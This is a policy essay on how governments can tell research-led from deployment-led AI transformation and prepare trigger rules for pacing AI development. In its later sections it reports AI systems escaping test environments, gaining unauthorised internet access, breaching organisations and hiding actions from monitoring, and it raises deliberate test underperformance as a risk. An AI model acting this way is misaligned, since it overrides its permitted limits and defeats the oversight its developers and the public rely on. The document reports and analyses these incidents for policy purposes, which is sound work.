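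But AI doesn't speed up every part of defence equally. Suppose a company needs 10 days to find a flaw and write a fix, then 50 days to test and install it. An AI that did the first part in one day would cut the total only from 60 days to 51. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cyber capabilities double about every 5 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly 150-fold over Patchlight's three years, or more than 20,000-fold if automated research halved the doubling time. A defence that depends on repairing each flaw before an attacker finds it could easily fall behind. Rewriting code so that a whole class of flaw can't occur is more robust, because it works however capable the attacker is.

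Biological defence starts from a worse position. The Institute for Progress paper argues that attacks cost less than defences, take less time and benefit more from AI. Attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI may supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have the right skills, so governments can intervene at those steps. The trial of laboratory novices gives this some support, but it tested models from mid-2025.

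Both sides want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Fist and colleagues would also spend $80 million a year to detect new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. They want stockpiles of respirators and medicines, factories on standby to make more, and large trials of air-cleaning technology. All of this would help against a natural pandemic, so it is worth having even if AI never helps a terrorist.

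The main danger in a research-led transformation is starting preparations too late. Stockpiled respirators work however fast research moves, but nobody can build and equip a factory in a six-month warning period, so governments should begin with the measures that take longest. Restricting access to the most dangerous biological capabilities is also easier to justify than restricting cyber capabilities, because defenders gain less from the biological ones.

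In a research-led transformation, respirators and secure software may limit what an escaped AI system can do, but they won't restrain a company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's.

### Which choices can a government undo?

A company can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall them once they are public. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on its cyber index.

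A delay can be worthwhile even when immediate release looks good on average. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that releasing a model is worth 12 if it is harmless and −60 if it enables serious attacks, and that the chance of serious attacks is 10%. Immediate release has an expected value of 4.8. A three-month delay for testing reduces the benefit of a harmless model from 12 to 9. If the tests catch every dangerous model, waiting is worth 8.1. If they catch only half, it is worth 5.1, barely better than releasing at once. With perfect tests, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 5%.

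A legislature can repeal a licensing rule, but it may not want to, because by then officials have jobs enforcing it and it protects licensed companies from competitors. Kapoor and Narayanan describe one case in which the government's controls were loosened and another in which they were expanded. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After terrorists began using dynamite, the government expanded FBI surveillance, and the public accepted it.

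Persistent licensing can do serious harm, but people can keep campaigning to end it, whereas no campaign can undo the publication of weights. This difference favours a short delay for models that might be dangerous, but not permanent licensing for all models, particularly if the legislature can make the delay expire unless it votes to renew it.

Export controls are only partly reversible. An official can lift them in a day, but can't retrieve chips that companies sold before the controls began. Lifting them also wouldn't close the chip factories that another country had built in response. Faster adoption becomes harder to reverse as organisations dismiss staff, lose skills and redesign their work around AI. But a hospital that kept its old procedures and practised using them could still switch off a faulty model the same afternoon.

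## Which observations should shift priorities?

A government that has kept some options open needs to know what evidence should lead it to use them. An observation helps distinguish research-led from deployment-led transformation only if it is more likely under one than the other, and most news about AI would be unsurprising under either.

### How far should one signal move a forecast?

Suppose an official puts the probability of the research-led case at 40%. She then sees a signal that she would expect with probability 0.6 in that case and 0.3 in the deployment-led case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives her a new estimate:

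(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

This takes her estimate past 50%, the threshold above which laboratory oversight is the best programme in the earlier payoff example. If she looks for the signal and doesn't find it, her estimate falls to about 28%. A signal with a probability of 0.9 in both cases leaves her estimate at 40%, however dramatic the news coverage.

A second signal of the same strength would raise her estimate from 57% to 73%, but only if it were independent of the first. In November 2026, a METR report, a share prospectus and dozens of news articles all described faster research at Anthropic, and all drew on Anthropic's internal data. An official who counted each as a separate signal would soon be nearly certain on the basis of a single source.

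The 0.6 and 0.3 are judgements. It helps to write them down before seeing the result, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

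Such a steep rise is more likely in the research-led case, but the index has weaknesses. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A cutoff can also exaggerate a gradual change. If tasks with four or fewer human corrections counted as AI-led, and a quarter of all tasks went from needing five corrections in February to three in August, the index would jump by 25 points even though people were still correcting all of those tasks.

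The share of tasks automated also differs from the resulting gain in progress. In the strictest case of Jones's formula, fully automating 26% of the tasks would let the same research budget produce only about 35% more progress (1 / 0.74). AI's help with the other tasks would add to that.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that by its own measurements it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone, a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention. The claim is therefore decent evidence that AI saves researchers time, but weak evidence that AI could run the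 research cycle.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested something closer to the whole cycle. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. The test is useful because experts outside the AI companies judged the work, but it covered only two papers. If agents produced acceptable research half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since.

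### Is progress speeding up?

Faster progress would be better evidence than a high share of automated tasks, because automated research is supposed to produce it. Anthropic's view of its own progress changed during the autumn. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration is likely.

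In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. But on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. The earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration is therefore out of date, though the new one is partly a forecast.

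The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

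METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If both figures are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9.

There are several rival explanations:

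- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.
- Companies may have found a good method that will run out. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind such models, takes up a sizeable share of compute.

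METR also considered other causes of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR thinks that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

The industry as a whole doesn't show the same doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the best released models have gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024. The best score rose 17 points, from 150 to 167, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It would have risen about 30 points if the pace had doubled to 28 points a year. The two findings are compatible because METR studied one company and included models the public has never used. Adding recent internal results raised the estimate for Anthropic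 from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

How far METR's report should move an official depends on how likely she thinks its finding would be in a deployment-led transformation. If she would have expected a doubling with probability 0.7 in the research-led case and 0.35 in the deployment-led case, her probability that the transformation is research-led rises from 40% to 57%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow that methods could improve very quickly without transforming the economy, might accept every figure in the report but use 0.7 and 0.6. His probability would rise from 40% to only 44%.

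### Would the acceleration continue?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of AI progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. If algorithms and training compute each contribute half of normal progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, so that progress rises with the square root of each, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times as much, and perhaps 10 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

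The answer depends on the weights, and with two thirds of the weight on labour, the same tripling would take only about five times as much labour. The formula also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. If labour could hardly replace compute at all, as in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate, no amount of it would be enough. A confirmed doubling would therefore be evidence against the tightest compute bottleneck, provided that experiment compute had not grown faster too. METR ruled out faster growth only for training compute, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

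Even a real doubling needn't lead to an explosion. AI could help a laboratory a great deal while the next improvement adds little to that help. The feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model would then stay below the self-sustaining level, as it was in their July calibration. METR's November report is evidence of how much AI helps now, but only indirect evidence of how quickly that help is growing.

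The next change in pace is therefore more informative than the current pace. If progress rose from twice the old rate to three times and then five, it would be hard to believe that the feedback loop was fading. The research-led case would look less likely if progress fell back to 1.3 times the old rate after reasoning methods matured. METR saw no important bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its understanding changed several times during the assessment.

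Measuring such changes takes time, which a research-led transformation may not allow. After a year of faster progress, the confidence interval for Anthropic still runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

### Algorithms, and the time around the loop

A more direct measure would track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a developer trains a small model to the same standard every six months. If the compute required falls from 100 units to 50 and then 25, algorithms are improving at a steady rate. If it falls from 100 to 50 and then 12.5, their improvement is accelerating. This would show whether software progress was accelerating on a fixed number of chips, which a software-only explosion requires.

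METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, but there seems to be no comparable public series. Publishing one would reveal less than publishing the methods, though Anthropic might still object that it would help competitors. The figures would also need some checking, because distilling a larger model, for example, would reduce the small model's compute without any new discovery. More researchers or more experiments could also speed up progress without any contribution from AI.

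*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds another quantity to watch, the generation time, which is the time between using one model for research and using the better model that results. In the paper's mathematical model, growth can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Those dates are close together, but two of the models could be versions of the same project, so the time between them may not be the generation time.

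A voluntary delay can also change this indicator. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January. A longer generation time in early 2027 might therefore reflect caution rather than a technical limit.

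Evaluators could use the 14-day wait to estimate AI's effect on capability research by comparing the pace of that research during the wait with its pace after researchers get the new model. Safety and security work is exempt from the wait, so it could serve as a rough comparison group. Two weeks is short, and researchers could hold back their best ideas until the wait ends. But repeating the comparison across several models would provide better evidence than another staff poll.

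### The gap between internal and released models

Rodriguez reports that all three of the unreleased models in METR's report were stronger than any Anthropic model the public had used. We would expect the gap between unreleased and public models to grow if companies began to value their models more for research than for sale. A deployment-led transformation gives companies more reason to release good models quickly.

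A company may hold a model back to strengthen safeguards, because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because it is waiting for the government's permission. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and, according to Amodei, probably gave up much of its lead. A safety hold is about equally likely whether research or deployment leads the transformation, so the length of a delay shouldn't shift an official's priorities much.

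The company's actions during the gap are more informative. She has a reason to raise her estimate if it gives 20,000 agents access to the model and moves chips from customers to research, but not if it keeps the model in secure storage while engineers fix its safeguards. Compute records could help distinguish these cases, but TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify when a postponed training run was due to begin or when it actually begins.

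### Is AI changing ordinary work?

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*). Both figures come from the same question in a Census Bureau survey, so a change in wording can't explain the rise. Adoption would reach half of firms in a little under five years if it kept rising at the same rate, or in about three and a half years if it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies.

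The survey measures how many firms use AI, not how much difference it makes. A law firm where one partner drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its document review. Managers may also not know which AI tools their staff use, as with the doctors who began using ChatGPT while their hospitals were still deliberating.

Profits would be better evidence than adoption that organisations had changed how they work. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The agents may not help much yet, companies may be paying for new systems before they benefit, or competition may be passing the gains to customers through lower prices. The survey question also can't detect growth in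 existing gains, because a company where AI's contribution rises from 1% to 10% of profit answers "yes" both times.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At those figures, releases per unit of coding activity fall by about half. Some of the extra code may improve quality or go into internal software, and downloads may rise later. Still, the gap is a good reason to measure what customers receive as well as what workers produce.

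Employment figures are more worrying for some young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who study payroll records, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI could be replacing the tasks that employers normally give to beginners, but higher interest rates, or a correction after technology companies overhired during the pandemic, could also have affected these jobs. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if the gap grew fastest at employers that had adopted AI and also appeared in exposed jobs outside technology.

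Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption in a gradual, deployment-led transformation, so slow adoption alone isn't a sign of a research-led one. Weak adoption figures should therefore lower the probability of fast deployment more than they raise the probability of a research-led transformation.

### Code and revenue are poor guides

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is weak evidence of a research-led transformation. Writing code is also ordinary work, and AI is good at it because a computer can check much of the result. If the official would expect such a share with probability 0.95 in the research-led case and 0.85 in the deployment-led case, her probability of the research-led case rises only from 40% to 43%.

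A high share of AI-written code also doesn't make research proportionally faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under every economic model he tried, this meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

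Strong revenue should not shift priorities, because it is likely under either transformation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 2026, and revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Customers paying for AI is consistent with a deployment-led transformation, but Anthropic also uses the revenue to buy chips for research, and it still had an operating margin of minus 3%.

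Growth in total revenue can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. If a company with revenue of 1 grows tenfold each year and one with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold, their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

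Revenue figures would be more useful if they were broken down by customer and task. Growing sales to hospitals that renew their contracts would be evidence of lasting deployment, whereas sales to other AI developers might reflect spending on research.

### Why self-reported figures need checking

Anthropic's staff estimated in Slack polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. This is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered them quickly, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor, since a researcher who finishes her code in an hour may still wait two days for an experiment.

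In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Those are small requests, and a 4-fold or 12-fold figure is hard to interpret without these details.

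Experiments have problems too. METR compared tasks done with and without AI to try to measure how much it speeds up software developers. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The study may therefore have missed the developers who benefit most, which would make its estimate too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

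Companies' own figures can be too low as well as too high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just 0.03 below the threshold, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The data are far too uncertain to settle a difference of 0.03, so a policy that depends on one exact number will invite arguments.

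METR is more independent than a company's own staff. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

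That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a government evaluator with secure facilities. The evaluator could recalculate the trend from raw scores, leave out one benchmark at a time, and check whether the acceleration remains. It could also ask every developer for the same measures, since a doubling at Anthropic alone might come from that company's circumstances, which would be a much less likely explanation if four developers showed the same doubling.

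### What each signal should change

The table groups the signals by the decision they could affect. The readings are the latest available in early December 2026, though several economic readings date from August.

| Signal | What each picture predicts | Current reading | Who measures it | How it could mislead | Priority it should move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of research | Research-led: approaches full automation before wide use. Deployment-led: may stall on the hardest tasks | 26% at Anthropic in August; under 1% in February | Anthropic | AI rates the work; tasks differ in importance | Tests of research ability before release |
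| Pace of capability progress | Research-led: keeps accelerating. Deployment-led: steady, or a temporary rise | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic; no doubling among the best released models | METR; Epoch AI | Tasks are easy to check; the baseline may be slow | Embedded evaluators and duties on internal use |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Research-led: falls faster each period. Deployment-led: falls at a steadier rate | No public series | Developers | Training on a larger model's outputs | Protection of algorithms |
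| Gap between internal and released models | Research-led: widens while agents use the models. Deployment-led: stays short | Three stronger unreleased models at Anthropic in October | METR, from company data | Safety holds and blocked releases | Security before release |
| Firm adoption | Research-led: may lag. Deployment-led: spreads to more demanding work | 22% of US firms, up from 18% | US Census Bureau | Trivial use counts | Staff for sector regulators |
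| Effects on profits | Research-led: small at first outside AI companies. Deployment-led: spread across industries | 37% of respondents report any effect, unchanged | McKinsey | Self-reports; gains may go to customers | Tax policy and support for adoption |
| Software releases compared with coding | Research-led: may lag. Deployment-led: releases catch up | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Misses quality and internal software | Field trials at work |
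| Employment of young workers | Research-led: little early change. Deployment-led: falls in exposed jobs, then more widely | 19% below peers in the most exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Interest rates and earlier over-hiring | Training and income support |
| AI's share of code | High in both | Over 80% at Anthropic in May | Anthropic | Code isn't research | None on its own |
| Developers' revenue | Rising in both | $33.2 billion at Anthropic in nine months | Anthropic | Sales also pay for research | None on its own |

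Some signals justify action even if they don't help distinguish research-led from deployment-led transformation. A regulator should help young workers who can't find jobs whether or not AI is also automating research. The last column therefore covers only where extra money and attention should go, not which problems deserve some already.

### When both sets of signals rise

Better models can do more research and more ordinary work, so both sets of signals may rise together, as they have at Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only interactive use. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Junior posts had also become a smaller share of its technical hiring.

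The extra code could speed up AI research, while the sales and contracts are ordinary office work. An economist looking for signs of deployment and an evaluator looking for signs of automated research could each find them in the same company. Wilmers and colleagues also found that reading all their agents' output would take even non-technical staff half their working week, so human attention could limit both research and deployment.

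Research-led and deployment-led transformation also feed each other, as in Cunningham and colleagues' economic loop. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies depend on the adoption of their systems and that faster model development won't remove the obstacles to adoption. If so, a laboratory would struggle to stay far ahead of the economy for long. This constraint would be weaker if investors were willing to fund years of research in advance.

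An official should keep two forecasts, one for self-sustaining acceleration inside laboratories and one for large economic effects from wide use. She might put the first at 35% and the second at 75%, which add up to more than 100% because both could happen. With a single probability, any observation that raised the research-led case would have to lower the deployment-led one.

If both forecasts rise, she has a case for a larger total budget, not for moving money from hospitals to laboratories. She needs to choose between them only where they compete for something scarce, such as the same 20 test engineers, and timing should then matter a lot. She has more reason to assign the engineers this month to an acceleration in research that could happen before the next two quarterly reports are out than to a change in employment that will take five years, even if the slower change is more likely.

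## How can a shift of priorities be prepared in advance?

A signal of faster research helps a government only if it can act in time. Suppose a new oversight office takes 24 months to set up (12 to pass the law and 12 to hire staff), and the signal comes 6 months before the office is needed. Work must then begin 18 months before the signal, when nobody has a particular reason to expect one. If officials rely on a quarterly report, they may learn of the signal 3 months late, in which case work must begin 21 months before they learn of it.

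A government can shorten the 24 months. If it recruits while the legislature debates, the job might take 12 months, and it could start 6 months before the signal. If the law and a core staff already exist and expansion takes 3 months, it can wait for the signal and still have 3 months to spare.

Preparing early means running the US testing centre before it is needed, and 18 months of that would cost $126 million at the $84 million a year the Institute for Progress proposes. The government might spend that money on a danger that never arrives, although some of the staff would be useful anyway.

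### What to put in place

A trigger rule lets a legislature debate an action before anyone knows which company it will affect. It works only if the rule's definitions stay current, so Winter and Bullock want agencies to maintain them. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 allowed this. Winter and Bullock think legislators later added the fixed $100 million cost threshold to reassure start-ups. A law could keep its definitions current and still reassure start-ups by letting an agency move a research-spending threshold within a set range, such as $500 million to $3 billion. A start-up that spends $100 million would then know the rule didn't apply to it.

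Some choices are hard to leave to an agency. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but the AI Act attaches the duties to models, and the Office can't attach them to companies instead.

Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on as staff in an emergency. Training 100 reservists for 10 days a year would take about as many working days as five full-time employees work in a year. Reservists would need security clearances and conflict-of-interest checks beforehand. Many would presumably work for the companies they might have to inspect, and those companies would want them most during a surge in research.

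Budgets can also be flexible. The US centre could commit 70% of its $84 million to a fixed core and let its director move the other 30%, about $25 million, between laboratory testing and studies of AI at work. The $25 million would pay for about 55 people at the centre's planned cost per employee. Much of this money should go on short contracts, because a clinician who runs hospital trials can't easily switch to testing research agents.

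Reviews should have fixed dates, perhaps every six months, so that officials look at the evidence even when there is no crisis. The law should also specify what happens if nobody completes the review. Letting a restriction lapse is a sensible default, but evaluators' access should continue so that a missed review doesn't deprive the government of information.

### A trigger in full

The example rule below measures the pace of capability progress inside a developer, and its action is adapted from the Institute for Progress's proposals.

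| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Measure | How fast the developer's best internal model improves on unpublished tests, compared with the industry's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Independent checker | The public evaluator, working from raw scores; a second organisation, which the developer doesn't pay, repeats the calculation |
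| Threshold | Both estimates are at least 2.5 times the earlier pace |
| Action | The developer moves a quarter of its capability-research compute to customers, safety research or security |
| Expiry | The action ends after 90 days unless a new assessment also passes the threshold; the whole rule lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it |
| Appeal | The developer has 5 days to appeal to judges with technical advisers, who rule within 15 days; the action applies meanwhile |

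METR put Anthropic's pace in October at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, so this rule would not have applied to the company then. A developer could try to stay below the threshold by making its models underperform in tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by training the models further on the test tasks and having AI systems review the company's research records.

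Such measurements are rough. Suppose that progress at twice the old pace is harmless, progress at three times the old pace is dangerous, and evaluators make errors about as large as METR's. Suppose also that of 100 assessments, 90 concern harmless developers and 10 concern dangerous ones. A false alarm costs $1 billion in delayed products and research. A missed alarm costs either $5 billion or $50 billion, counting only the harm that the action would have prevented.

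| Threshold | False alarms | Missed alarms | Total cost if a miss costs $5 billion | Total cost if a miss costs $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45 | 0.1 | $45 billion | $48 billion |
| 2.5 times | 7 | 1.3 | $14 billion | $70 billion |
| 3 times | 0.5 | 5 | $25 billion | $250 billion |

The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three if a miss costs $5 billion, and the lowest is cheapest if a miss costs $50 billion. But a huge danger doesn't by itself justify a low threshold. If shifting compute for 90 days would do little to prevent a disaster, missing the alarm costs little more than catching it, and the government needs a more effective response.

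Requiring two high readings in a row would remove most false alarms, but with quarterly assessments it would use up 3 of the 6 months of warning. The second organisation would catch a biased or careless calculation but not a flaw in tests that both organisations use, so it is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

### How advance commitments held up in 2026

Anthropic had its own trigger rule for more than two years. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if the safeguards for a given level of capability weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) released a new version without this pledge on 24 February. According to Firstpost, the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

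People disagreed about how firm a promise this had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that the policy had read as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regrets the loss of hard commitments but credits the company for dropping them openly instead of quietly before a release.

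This is good evidence against relying on a rule that one company writes, can change and bears the burden of alone. It is weaker evidence against a legal trigger, which would also bind that company's domestic rivals.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later in the year. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had suspended part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the main pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

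By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. There doesn't seem to be a public date for restarting the evaluations.

OpenAI's next pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

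OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so the public waited twice as long for the news as the pause had lasted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

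These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for days or weeks and then resume it. They are weak evidence on whether it would stop for months, or because research was going too well. They were responses to AI systems escaping, which is embarrassing and easy to recognise. In each case the company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

The US government has imposed limits too. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that prompted the Anthropic restrictions. So officials can already act quickly, but they have not published a threshold that companies could prepare for or dispute.

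### What would "pacing" mean?

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want to be able to slow down later and aren't asking for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. Every laboratory might be better off if all slowed down, but one that slows alone loses ground to the rest.

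Fist and colleagues responded to the letter with a two-part plan. First, CAISI would work with companies and outside experts to specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. Second, if a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the shift of chips and staff described earlier. Some of those chips and staff could go to strengthening society's defences.

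Their example thresholds vary widely. One is a rate of improvement, as in the trigger above. Others are an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption method, one that designs and helps make a biological weapon below a set cost, or misbehaving models that together cause a certain amount of harm within a set period. The last is the easiest to verify but the least useful for prevention, because it is met only after the harm has occurred.

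The plan is also looser than a trigger rule, because crossing a threshold would only prompt "consideration" of the shift, and neither the government nor the companies would commit to carrying it out. Fist and colleagues think most of the value lies in planning for the day after an explosion in capabilities. That is fair for a first draft, but an official with six months of warning could spend much of that time deciding whether to act.

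The AI Futures Project has more forceful options, which it calls tentative:

- The government could order a temporary pause, for instance by requiring developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- It could require at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, leaving 5% for work on capabilities.
- It could let developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.
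- It could cap the risk that each company's work creates, with independent assessors estimating that risk.

The 70% rule would need supporting rules, because a developer could otherwise pay a customer to generate training data on its behalf. The AI Futures Project would therefore also ban purchases of AI-generated data and training on customers' data. Even with these bans, a software-only intelligence explosion might run on the remaining 5%. The group concedes that most of the extra time from fixed shares comes early, when AI systems are less capable and time is less valuable.

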